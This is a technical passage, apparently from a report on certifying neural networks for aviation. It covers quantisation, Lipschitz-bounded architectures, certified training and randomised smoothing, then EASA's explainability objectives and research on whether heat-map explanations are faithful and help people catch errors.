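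Quantisation makes a larger change by storing numbers with far fewer digits, often as 8-bit integers, so that a network fits on a small computer. In the two-input example, suppose the computer rounds h₁ and h₂ to multiples of a fixed step, each input again varies by 0.1, and the requirement is y ≥ 0.7.

| Rounding step | Lowest y | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | Met |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Met |
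| 0.3 | 0.6 | Violated |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Met |

At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, for example, a step of 0.3 rounds h₁ from 1.3 to 1.2 and h₂ from 0.5 to 0.6, though the coarser step of 0.5 is safe. Mirco Giacobbe, Thomas Henzinger and Mathias Lechner found the same irregularity in trained networks in *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), so a team cannot assume that a network that is robust with fewer bits will stay robust with more.

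To address this gap, EASA's objective IMP-06 requires the applicant to list the properties that the trained network should keep and verify that conversion, optimisation and implementation have not harmed them. EASA expects this to need specific methods such as formal verification. If quantisation affects behaviour, the applicant must also assess it as part of training and verification, under LM-06. Under IMP-09 and IMP-10, the applicant then repeats the stability and robustness checks on the version that will run on the aircraft.

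One way to meet IMP-06 is to prove more than the specification requires and use the margin to absorb the differences. The exact network's output never falls below 0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.1. With a rounding step of 0.1, h₁ and h₂ are each off by at most 0.05, so y is off by at most 0.1 and the requirement still holds. With a step of 0.2, the error in y could reach 0.2, so this argument fails, even though the table shows that the property still holds. The margin method is therefore sound but incomplete, like interval bounds.

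The limit on the difference has to hold for every input in the set, so agreement on the test images is not enough. *ReluDiff* (2020), by Brandon Paulsen and colleagues, calculates such limits by analysing two similar networks together. The competition's new specification format also allows a property to refer to more than one network, which could make such comparisons routine.

A team can also verify the quantised network directly. Integer arithmetic gives the same results on every processor as long as no number grows too large for its format, so the proof can apply to exactly what the aircraft's computer will do. But Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks bit by bit is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of verifying ordinary ReLU networks, and probably harder.

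If the aircraft will use floating-point numbers, the verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding never makes a bound too optimistic. PyRAT, the French program that came third, offers floating-point soundness on ordinary processors. The analysis must also allow for rounding in the deployed network, which depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. On graphics processors that order can vary from run to run, and EASA says such hardware will need its own guidance.

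## Robustness built in by architecture or training

Konstantin Kaulen's image networks in the previous section were easier to verify than most because he had trained them with verification in mind. This approach, certified training, is one of three main ways to build robustness into a network. Engineers can also choose an architecture whose output cannot change quickly as the input changes, or add random noise to many copies of an input and take the network's most common answer. Each method gives a certificate for individual inputs, but the certificates cover different changes to the input and require very different amounts of computation.

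The usual alternative, adversarial training, does not prove that a network is robust. Each training step alters the images to raise the loss, and the network learns from the altered images. This often protects against known attacks, but a stronger attack may still succeed, and the resulting networks are hard to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that a verifier allowed 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images on any of five such networks.

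### Limiting how fast the output can change

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′

Distance here usually means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The previous section mostly used the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single value. If L is known, a version of EASA's stability formula holds for every possible input, because an input change smaller than δ changes the output by less than L·δ.

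The bounds for successive layers multiply. If one layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, the two together can increase it at most sixfold. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the bound is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. A ReLU never increases a distance, so its bound is 1.

In the two-input network from the previous section, the first layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Their squares add up to 2(x₁² + x₂²), so the layer stretches every vector by exactly √2. The output y = h₁ − h₂ has weights 1 and −1, which also give a factor of √2. L is therefore at most √2 · √2 = 2.

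At (1, 0.5), y is 1, so the input must move by at least 1/2 = 0.5 before y can reach zero and change sign. The nearest point where y is zero is (1, 0), exactly 0.5 away, so no method could certify a larger radius there. At (−1, 2), y is also 1 and the certified radius is again 0.5, but the nearest zero is about 0.71 away, so the certificate is correct but smaller than it could be.

For a network that gives each class a score, the certified radius is

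r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The margin is the difference between the top score and the runner-up. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most L·d. The margin shrinks most when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by L·d/√2 each, so it shrinks by at most √2·L·d. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 for "runway" and 0.2 for "no runway", the margin is 0.7, and the radius within which the classification cannot change is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49.

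*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that computing this certificate takes only one run of the network. An aircraft's computer could therefore calculate it for every image in flight, whereas a verifier may need minutes per image. As with any proof of stability, the network's answer may still be wrong.

### Keeping the bound tight

An ordinary ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but multiplying the layer bounds usually overestimates it greatly. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Over twenty layers, bounds of 2 per layer multiply to about a million.

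A large margin also does not guarantee robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph for an ordinary 56-layer network. The margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

Designers keep the bound tight by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Any number of orthogonal layers has a combined constant of exactly 1. The software can guarantee orthogonality by calculating the weights from numbers that training may adjust freely, much as it guaranteed the signs of the weights in the monotone network. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the free number could be an angle, and the weights would describe a rotation by that angle. An older method adds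 a penalty to the loss for departures from orthogonality, which brings the matrices close to orthogonal but does not guarantee that they are.

The ReLU activation function sets negative values to zero between layers, which can shrink distances and, after many layers, leave the network with small margins. GroupSort instead sorts the values within small groups, which preserves the vector's norm, as does taking the absolute value of some of the values.

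In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use absolute values and update each orthogonal matrix by small rotations during training. They also had to replace convolutions, which most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

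The restriction rules out other popular designs, such as transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Orthogonality alone does not produce useful certificates, because a network can have L = 1 and tiny margins. The loss therefore has to penalise any margin below √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius the team wants to certify. *Orthogonium* (2025), which describes a library of orthogonal layers, reports a slowdown of only about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions. But the largest version of LipNeXt has two billion weights, which would be a problem for an aircraft's computer.

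The certificate is also only as reliable as the program that calculates L. A common method approaches the largest stretching factor from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that J. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in one well-known certifier while formally verifying a replacement. In one demonstration, the flawed certifier certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on a larger share of the digits than it had left uncertified.

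LipNeXt's stated radii may also be too large, because it approximates its rotations and trains with low-precision numbers. If each of 32 layers stretched vectors by a factor of 1.001, the network's Lipschitz constant L would be about 1.03 instead of 1, and every stated radius would be 3% too large. A team could correct for this by calculating an upper bound on L from the final stored weights.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

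Certified training keeps the ordinary architecture and changes the loss. For each training image, it calculates interval bounds on the class scores over all the allowed changes to the image. It then computes the loss as if the correct class had its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. No attack within the allowed changes can cause a greater loss, so lowering this loss makes the network more robust. Lowering it also favours networks for which the bounds are tight.

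When each input to the two-input network can vary by 0.1 around (1, 0.5), interval bounds prove only that y is at least 0.6, although its true minimum is 0.8. Another network, y = 2·max(0, x₂), matches the first network's output at every point in that box, and interval bounds find its exact minimum. An ordinary loss would be the same for both networks, but the certified loss is lower for the second, which is easier to verify.

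Surprisingly, interval bounds have trained better networks in practice than tighter bounds, such as linear relaxation. Melis and colleagues cite Nikola Jovanović and colleagues, who attribute this to tighter bounds making the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. Linear relaxation places a line α·z below each undecided ReLU, and a common rule sets α to 1 if the upper limit u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. With l = −1, raising u from 0.99 to 1.01 makes the lowest point of that line jump from 0 to −1, whereas interval bounds change gradually. Training follows the slope of the loss in small steps, and the slope is a poor guide across such jumps.

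Interval bounds have the opposite weakness, because they can restrict the network so much that it becomes inaccurate. Recent methods therefore mix the two kinds of loss:

loss = (1 − λ) · loss on an attacked image + λ · loss from interval bounds

The mixed loss gives weight 1 − λ to the loss under attack and weight λ to the loss from interval bounds, so λ = 0 is adversarial training and λ = 1 is pure interval training. With λ = 0.01, an attack loss of 0.2 and a bound loss of 5 give a mixed loss of about 0.25. Melis and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0005 to 0.05 on a set of small photographs. As λ fell, accuracy on clean and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped sharply because the verifier could no longer complete its proofs.

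The best current versions also learn from a "teacher", an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues instead train it to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. For CIFAR-10 photographs with changes of up to 2/255, they report 65.1% certified accuracy against De Palma's 64.6%, a difference too small to matter much. When they retrained both methods in the same setup, theirs led by 5.4 points, but they acknowledge that more tuning could help De Palma's.

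The guarantee has to come from a verifier after training, because the mixed loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. De Palma allowed the verifier up to 600 seconds per image. That is too slow to certify images as they arrive in flight, so certified training suits checks before approval.

### Voting under random noise

Randomised smoothing can be applied to any classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Two inputs that are close together produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their votes cannot differ much.

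Suppose the classifier picks the leading class on a noisy copy with probability p_A, and the runner-up with probability p_B. The answer then stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. Moving the input by d changes Φ⁻¹(p) for any class by at most d/σ. The top class's value can fall by that much while the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2d/σ.

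With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from how the network classifies noisy copies of the input, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If the network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 copies as "runway", Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.019 at 99.9% confidence. p_A is then at least 0.881 and p_B at most 0.119, and the certified radius falls to 0.59.

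Hu and colleagues, who work on the rival Lipschitz approach, consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate unacceptable in security-critical uses. They argue that reducing it takes many more samples, but in the example, cutting the chance from 0.1% to one in a billion with the same 10,000 samples lowers the radius only from 0.59 to 0.56.

The amount of computation is a more serious objection. At 10,000 copies per image, a runway camera that takes ten images a second would need 100,000 runs of the network per second. With σ = 0.5, 99.9% confidence and a unanimous vote, increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the certified radius only from about 1.6 to 1.9. A larger σ would also increase the radius, but it would hide details that the classifier needs.

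### What the certified networks achieve

Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of clean test images the network classified correctly, then the percentage it both classified correctly and certified. The ℓ2 radii of 0.14 and 0.42 are rounded from 36/255 and 108/255.

| Images | Changes covered | Earlier result | Recent result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | 74.6 / 61.4 (2021) | 85.0 / 73.2 | Hu and colleagues |
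| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | ℓ2, 0.14 | – | 92.7 / 81.7 | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | ℓ2, 0.42 | – | 92.7 / 55.8 | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 67.5 / 56.0 (interval bounds only) | 79.2 / 65.1 | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 48.5 / 35.3 (interval bounds only) | 53.7 / 35.8 | Melis and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 45.6 / 35.0 (2023) | 57.0 / 41.2 | Hu and colleagues |
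| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 18.8 / 14.2 (2023) | 41.0 / 22.4 | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 26.4 / 13.6 (no teacher) | 28.6 / 14.1 | De Palma |

Progress has been uneven. For input changes of up to 8/255, certified training has raised certified accuracy by only half a percentage point over plain interval bounds. SortNet, an older architecture designed to be 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, still does better, with 40.4% certified accuracy.

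Results for different norms are hard to compare. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 2/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 0.43, so a Lipschitz certificate would need that radius to cover all changes of up to 2/255 per value. At that radius, LipNeXt certifies at most 55.8% of images, even when generated images are added to its training data. Certified training reaches 65.1% for the same changes, so it is the better choice if every value may change a little.

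Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt's ImageNet results only with those of other Lipschitz networks, but randomised smoothing has certified a much larger share of images. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter certified 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in 2019. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% in 2022 by first removing the noise with a pretrained image generator. Any image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.14, the radius at which LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. The gap is large, although the comparison is not quite fair because Carlini and colleagues used models pretrained on much more data.

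All these radii are small for a high-resolution camera. The runway image has 786,432 values, so random sensor noise with a standard deviation of one intensity level (1/255) moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5, more than even a certified radius of 1 would cover. Fog that changed every value by 0.15, the change to the asphalt in the previous section, would move the image an ℓ2 distance of 133.

### Whether accuracy has to fall

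The certified networks in the table are all less accurate than the best ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 network that Göring and colleagues studied, for example, classified 95.7% of test images correctly. Researchers disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that making a classifier robust can make it less accurate. In their example, one strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many weak features each lean slightly towards it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class reverses the mean, so the classifier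 is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the attack but is right only 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy in this setting is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

The proof depends on inputs from different classes lying close together. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that classes in common image datasets are farther apart. In CIFAR-10, any two photographs from different classes differ by about 0.21 or more in at least one colour value, while the usual attacks change values by at most 8/255, or 0.03. A function could therefore classify all these photographs correctly even under such attacks.

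Limiting the Lipschitz constant doesn't rule out such a function either. Replacing any two-class classifier's score with the distance to its decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, leaves every answer the same. The new score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because moving an input by d changes the score by at most d. Brau and colleagues add that some 1-Lipschitz architectures can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired, though researchers have proved this only for networks with one output.

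These arguments concern which functions exist, and training may not find them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a common pattern in which adversarial training improves accuracy under attack but can reduce it on clean images. LipNeXt shows a similar pattern on ImageNet, where the version trained for a radius of 0.14 classifies 57.0% of clean images correctly and the version trained for a radius of 1 classifies 41.0% correctly.

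However, much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from the need for a proof. De Palma compared certified networks with their adversarially trained teachers on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255. The teacher classified 78.2% of clean images and 41.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 55.1% and 36.8% for the certified network. The certified network was therefore 23 points less accurate on clean images and no harder to attack, but the verifier proved it robust on 35.8% of the first 500 images, compared with none for the teacher.

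A shortage of training data also explains some of the loss. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training set, the same CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2% and its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2%. According to Brau and colleagues, Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training data adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. So for small changes to everyday photographs, the theory allows networks to be considerably more accurate and more robust than today's.

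The runway camera is a harder case, because images with different right answers can be very close together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the runway's outline passes through 300 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 0.03 in thick fog. If the runway moves by one pixel, 900 colour values change by 0.03 each, an ℓ2 distance of 0.9. All four predicted corners should also move by one pixel, a combined distance of 2. To follow the runway exactly, L must therefore be at least 2/0.9, or about 2.2. But to guarantee that sensor noise of length 3.5 never moves the corners by a combined distance of more than 2, L would have to be below 0.6. No architecture or extra data can satisfy both requirements, so the team would have to exclude such fog from the ODD or accept a weaker guarantee.

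### Use in industry

Most published work with industry is research, such as Vidot's work with Airbus on training networks to resist attacks. Researchers have also tried using Lipschitz networks to segment medical images. The DEEL project in Toulouse maintains an open library of Lipschitz layers, but getting such layers approved for use in an aircraft would take much more work.

Small networks that read sensors may be a better starting point than networks that process camera images. If each reading has the same amount of noise, the total noise for 15 readings is about 4 (√15) times the noise in one reading. For the runway camera, the factor is nearly 900. A Lipschitz bound that is useless for the camera network could therefore be quite informative for a network that estimates braking distance or the remaining life of a part.

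## Explainability: what is explained, to whom, and how an explanation is tested

A certificate can show that slight changes to the image will not make the output of the runway camera's network jump, but it does not show which parts of the image the output depends on. One network might find runways by their edges and another by the row of lights beside them, and both would score the same on any test set in which every runway has lights. Explainability is meant to reveal such differences. EASA's definition requires an account of how a result came about that is understandable, reliable and relevant, with suitable detail and timing.

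### Four words that authors mix up

Cima and colleagues warn that authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" with different and sometimes conflicting meanings, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that many people use the two words interchangeably. "Transparency" and "traceability" often appear beside them. The following distinctions are enough for the camera.

| Term | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
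| Transparency | Can people see what is inside? | The manufacturer shows the authority the weights, the code and the training images |
| Traceability | Where did this come from? | Records link the network to its images and training run |
| Interpretability | Can a person follow the model itself? | A person can follow a short list of rules, but not millions of weights |
| Explainability | Can people get an account of how a result came about? | A heat map marks the pixels that raised the "runway" score |

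A network can therefore be completely transparent and still unexplained. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) covers both models with built-in interpretability and post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has produced its output. The rest of this section is about post hoc explanations.

### Engineers, authorities and investigators

EASA names four groups who may need explanations: people who develop a system, approve it, work with it, or later analyse what it did. Developers, authorities and investigators all want to see in detail how the model works, find its errors and biases, and learn where it stops working. Nine objectives in Issue 2 address these needs. The last column of the table lists suggested evidence for the camera.

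| Objective | What the applicant should do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01, EXP-02 | List these people and what each needs to have explained | An entry saying that investigators must be able to tell a bad image from a bad answer |
| EXP-03 | Document the explanation methods that meet those needs | The heat-map method, its settings and the results of tests on it |
| EXP-04 | Give a level of confidence with the output | A comparison of predicted and measured corner errors |
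| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD | Trials in which the monitor has to catch haze and night images |
| EXP-06, EXP-07 | Monitor whether outputs and confidence stay within set limits | Trials with images that the network gets wrong |
| EXP-08, EXP-09 | Record the monitors' results and the data needed to explain behaviour later | A demonstration that an outsider can rebuild the sequence of inputs and outputs |

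Under EXP-02, explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. For EXP-03, EASA gives an illustrative list of methods. Some describe a whole image network, for example by finding the pictures that activate a unit most strongly, and others describe a single output, for example with heat maps.

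Six of the nine objectives, from EXP-04 onwards, do not require anyone to know why the network gave an answer. A confidence figure, some monitors and a recorder can satisfy them, and may also provide most of what an accident investigator needs. If the aircraft records every camera image (about 28 gigabytes an hour, uncompressed), investigators can rerun the same network on the ground, then alter an image and see whether the answer changes.

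### Pilots

The explanation a pilot needs depends on how much authority the system has. At EASA's Level 1A, a system adds information without changing the pilot's job, and existing rules for cockpit displays suffice. A camera system that only outlines the runway on a screen would probably belong here, so its pilots might never need a heat map. At Level 1B, a system helps the pilot choose between actions, and explanations become necessary. An example would be a camera system that also advises the crew whether to continue the landing or go around.

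| Objective | What the applicant should do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | State what needs explaining for each output | An analysis showing that "go around" needs a reason |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Simulator trials in which pilots say what the display means |
| EXP-12 | Make explanations relevant enough to judge the advice by | Trials that mix good and bad advice and count how often pilots accept each |
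| EXP-13, EXP-14 | Set the level of detail, and let users adjust it where the system allows | "Runway obscured" during the approach, with more detail on the ground |
| EXP-15, EXP-16 | Choose the timing, and give more on request | Measurements of how long pilots take to read and act |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | No suggestion in Issue 2 |
| EXP-18, EXP-19 | Train users to handle the monitors' warnings, and warn them of unsafe conditions in time | Procedures and simulator trials for a haze warning |

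EASA recognises that an explanation given during a time-critical situation may be useless. It therefore counts what pilots learn about the system in training as "latent" explainability, which they can draw on when they have no time to read.

EXP-17 matters most, because a clear and timely explanation can still do harm if it is false. It is also the objective on which applicants have the least guidance. SafeTRANS, a German competence cluster for safety in transport, identified the same gap in its *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), which lists as an open research question how to measure whether an explanation reflects what the model does.

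Later European texts still include explainability but may require less of it. Halldale lists it among the key elements of the framework in NPA 2025-07. In its September 2026 paper, EASA describes transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. That summary no longer mentions how the system arrives at its results. If the final rules followed this wording, a good manual and a reliable warning light could satisfy much of the requirement. Some systems in EASA's proposed Issue 3 operate with no user present, so only developers, authorities and investigators can receive explanations of them.

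### Two ways to make a heat map

An attribution method gives each input a number for its share of one output. The camera has several outputs, so the team must first pick one, such as the score for "runway in view". Colouring each pixel by its number produces a heat map.

Gradient-based methods calculate how fast the output changes as each input changes. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, would work like this for the camera:

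1. Choose a baseline image x′, for example a black one.
2. Fade from the baseline to the real image x in small steps.
3. At each step, calculate how much the score changes per unit of change in pixel i.
4. Average these values over all steps and multiply by the pixel's total change, xᵢ − xᵢ′.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the formula as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The numbers for all the pixels add up to the difference between the real image's score and the baseline's.

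The attributions that integrated gradients produces depend on the baseline. This can be checked by hand on the two-input network used earlier to illustrate proofs, y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, y is 1. On the straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to this point, x₁ is larger than x₂, so y = 2x₂, and the method attributes 1 to x₂ and 0 to x₁. With the baseline (0, 1), it attributes 0.67 to x₁ and −0.67 to x₂. The baseline has a similar effect on images. If it is black, a black tyre mark on the runway always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on it.

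Perturbation-based methods change the input and watch the output. LIME, by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near a given image. For the camera:

1. Divide the image into, say, 60 patches.
2. Make 1,000 copies, each with a random selection of patches painted grey.
3. Run the network on every copy and note the runway score.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the patches to these scores, counting copies more if they are closer to the original. A patch's weight in the sum is its heat.

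LIME doesn't need access to the network's weights, which helps if a supplier keeps them secret. However, the runway images with greyed-out patches that LIME generates are outside the ODD, so nobody has shown that the network behaves normally on them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building a classifier that decided by race on real records and by an irrelevant feature on the artificial records that LIME generates. LIME then mostly reported the irrelevant feature.

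Deletion and integrated gradients can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. In the two-input network, setting x₁ to zero lowers y by 0.5 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 1. Deletion therefore gives x₁ half as much credit as x₂, whereas integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives x₁ none. They differ because deletion measures the effect of removing an input altogether, while integrated gradients adds up small effects along a path.

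Suppose both methods colour the runway's edges red. An engineer knows that those pixels raised the score compared with a black image or with grey patches, which is some evidence against a network that relies only on the lights. But a network that responds to any bright strip with converging edges, including a road, could produce the same map. The map also does not show whether the predicted corners are within two pixels of their true positions, and it applies to only one image.

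### Whether the map reflects the network

In *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, Kshirsagar distinguishes plausible explanations, which agree with an expert's intuition, from faithful ones, which reflect the model's computation. A heat map that highlights the runway is plausible because a pilot would look there. Researchers have to alter the network, the image or the map to find out whether the explanation is also faithful.

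In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet photographs and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still resembled the object to the eye, partly because the formula multiplies by the pixel values.

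In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Again, some methods produced maps much like those for a properly trained network. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. This should worry the camera team, because a runway in an image consists largely of edges, so an edge detector would trace it well.

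The randomisation test is better at rejecting methods than at confirming them. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that completely random maps do very well on it, because they change when the network's weights are randomised, as the test requires.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou left the network unchanged and searched for barely visible changes to an image that would alter the explanation but not the network's answer. On 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, these changes displaced far more of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important by the explanation than random noise of the same size did. The same year, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues altered images to make heat maps take on shapes of their choice. In one case, the map spelled out that the explanation had been manipulated,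 while the network's output stayed nearly constant.

The two-input network shows how this can happen.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.51) | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| (0.51, 0.50) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Each input has changed by 0.01 and the output has barely changed, but the attribution to x₁ has fallen to zero. The small change in the inputs switched on the network's second unit, which changes the slope of the output without making the output jump. A Lipschitz bound or a proof of local robustness limits how much the output can change, but does not prevent its slope from changing abruptly. A team that shows heat maps to anyone therefore has to test the maps' stability separately.

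Deletion tests remove the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and measure how far the network's score falls. The score may fall only because an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) retrained the network after each deletion. When they removed 90% of each ImageNet picture at random and retrained, accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 63.5%. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, were no better than chance at choosing the pixels that mattered.

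Retraining the network for every map takes a lot of computation. *F-Fidelity* (2025), by Xu Zheng and colleagues, instead fine-tunes the network once on images with random parts masked, so that masked images resemble its training data. To test the measure itself, the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so that versions with less noise should score higher. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than older measures did.

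*XAI-Units* (2025), by Jun Rui Lee and colleagues, tests explanation methods on networks whose behaviour is already known, for example that certain inputs interact or cancel each other out, and checks whether the methods recover that behaviour. This avoids deletion, but somebody still has to decide what counts as the right explanation. Even though the workings of the two-input network are completely known, x₁ could reasonably get either no credit or half as much as x₂.

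Measures of faithfulness also give conflicting results. Lukas Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 17 explanation methods on 20 measures, across 7,560 combinations of method, measure, network and data, and found a high risk that these conflicts would make rankings of the methods unreliable. An applicant who needs evidence for EXP-17 could probably find a measure that favours the chosen method, so an authority should agree on the measure before seeing any results.

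### Whether people catch more errors

Even a faithful map is useful only if somebody draws the right conclusion from it. In the best test of this in a setting close to real work, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians saw predictions from both an ordinary AI model and one deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right.

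| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. Yet showing the heat maps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the clinicians' lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be zero. If pilots respond similarly, a heat map would give them little protection against a wrong "continue the landing" output, and they have less time than the clinicians did.

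Showing people the model's whole calculation may not help either. In experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

Results are better for people who inspect a model before anyone uses it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study was small, and the fault was chosen to be easy to see. The same students also judged the classifier both times, so a second look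 alone may account for some of the change.

Adebayo and colleagues tried harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to rely on a false cue and checked whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tested were mostly ineffective, especially for cues with no clear location in the image, such as a blurred background. A camera network that had learned to associate haze with one airport would have this kind of fault.

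### Whether safety needs explanations

Kshirsagar calls explainability a prerequisite for deployment because a radiologist cannot act on a prediction she cannot question. SafeTRANS adds that people cannot find the cause of a malfunction or challenge a decision if the reasons stay hidden. But both arguments depend on explanations helping people to question predictions, diagnose malfunctions and challenge decisions, and the X-ray study provides little evidence that they do so during operation.

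The main objection to requiring explanations is that proven performance would suffice. Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Patients were better served by evidence that a drug worked than by a convincing story about why it should. An airline passenger might prefer a camera with a very low, well-established error rate to a less accurate one that draws heat maps. EASA partly agrees, because it treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides.

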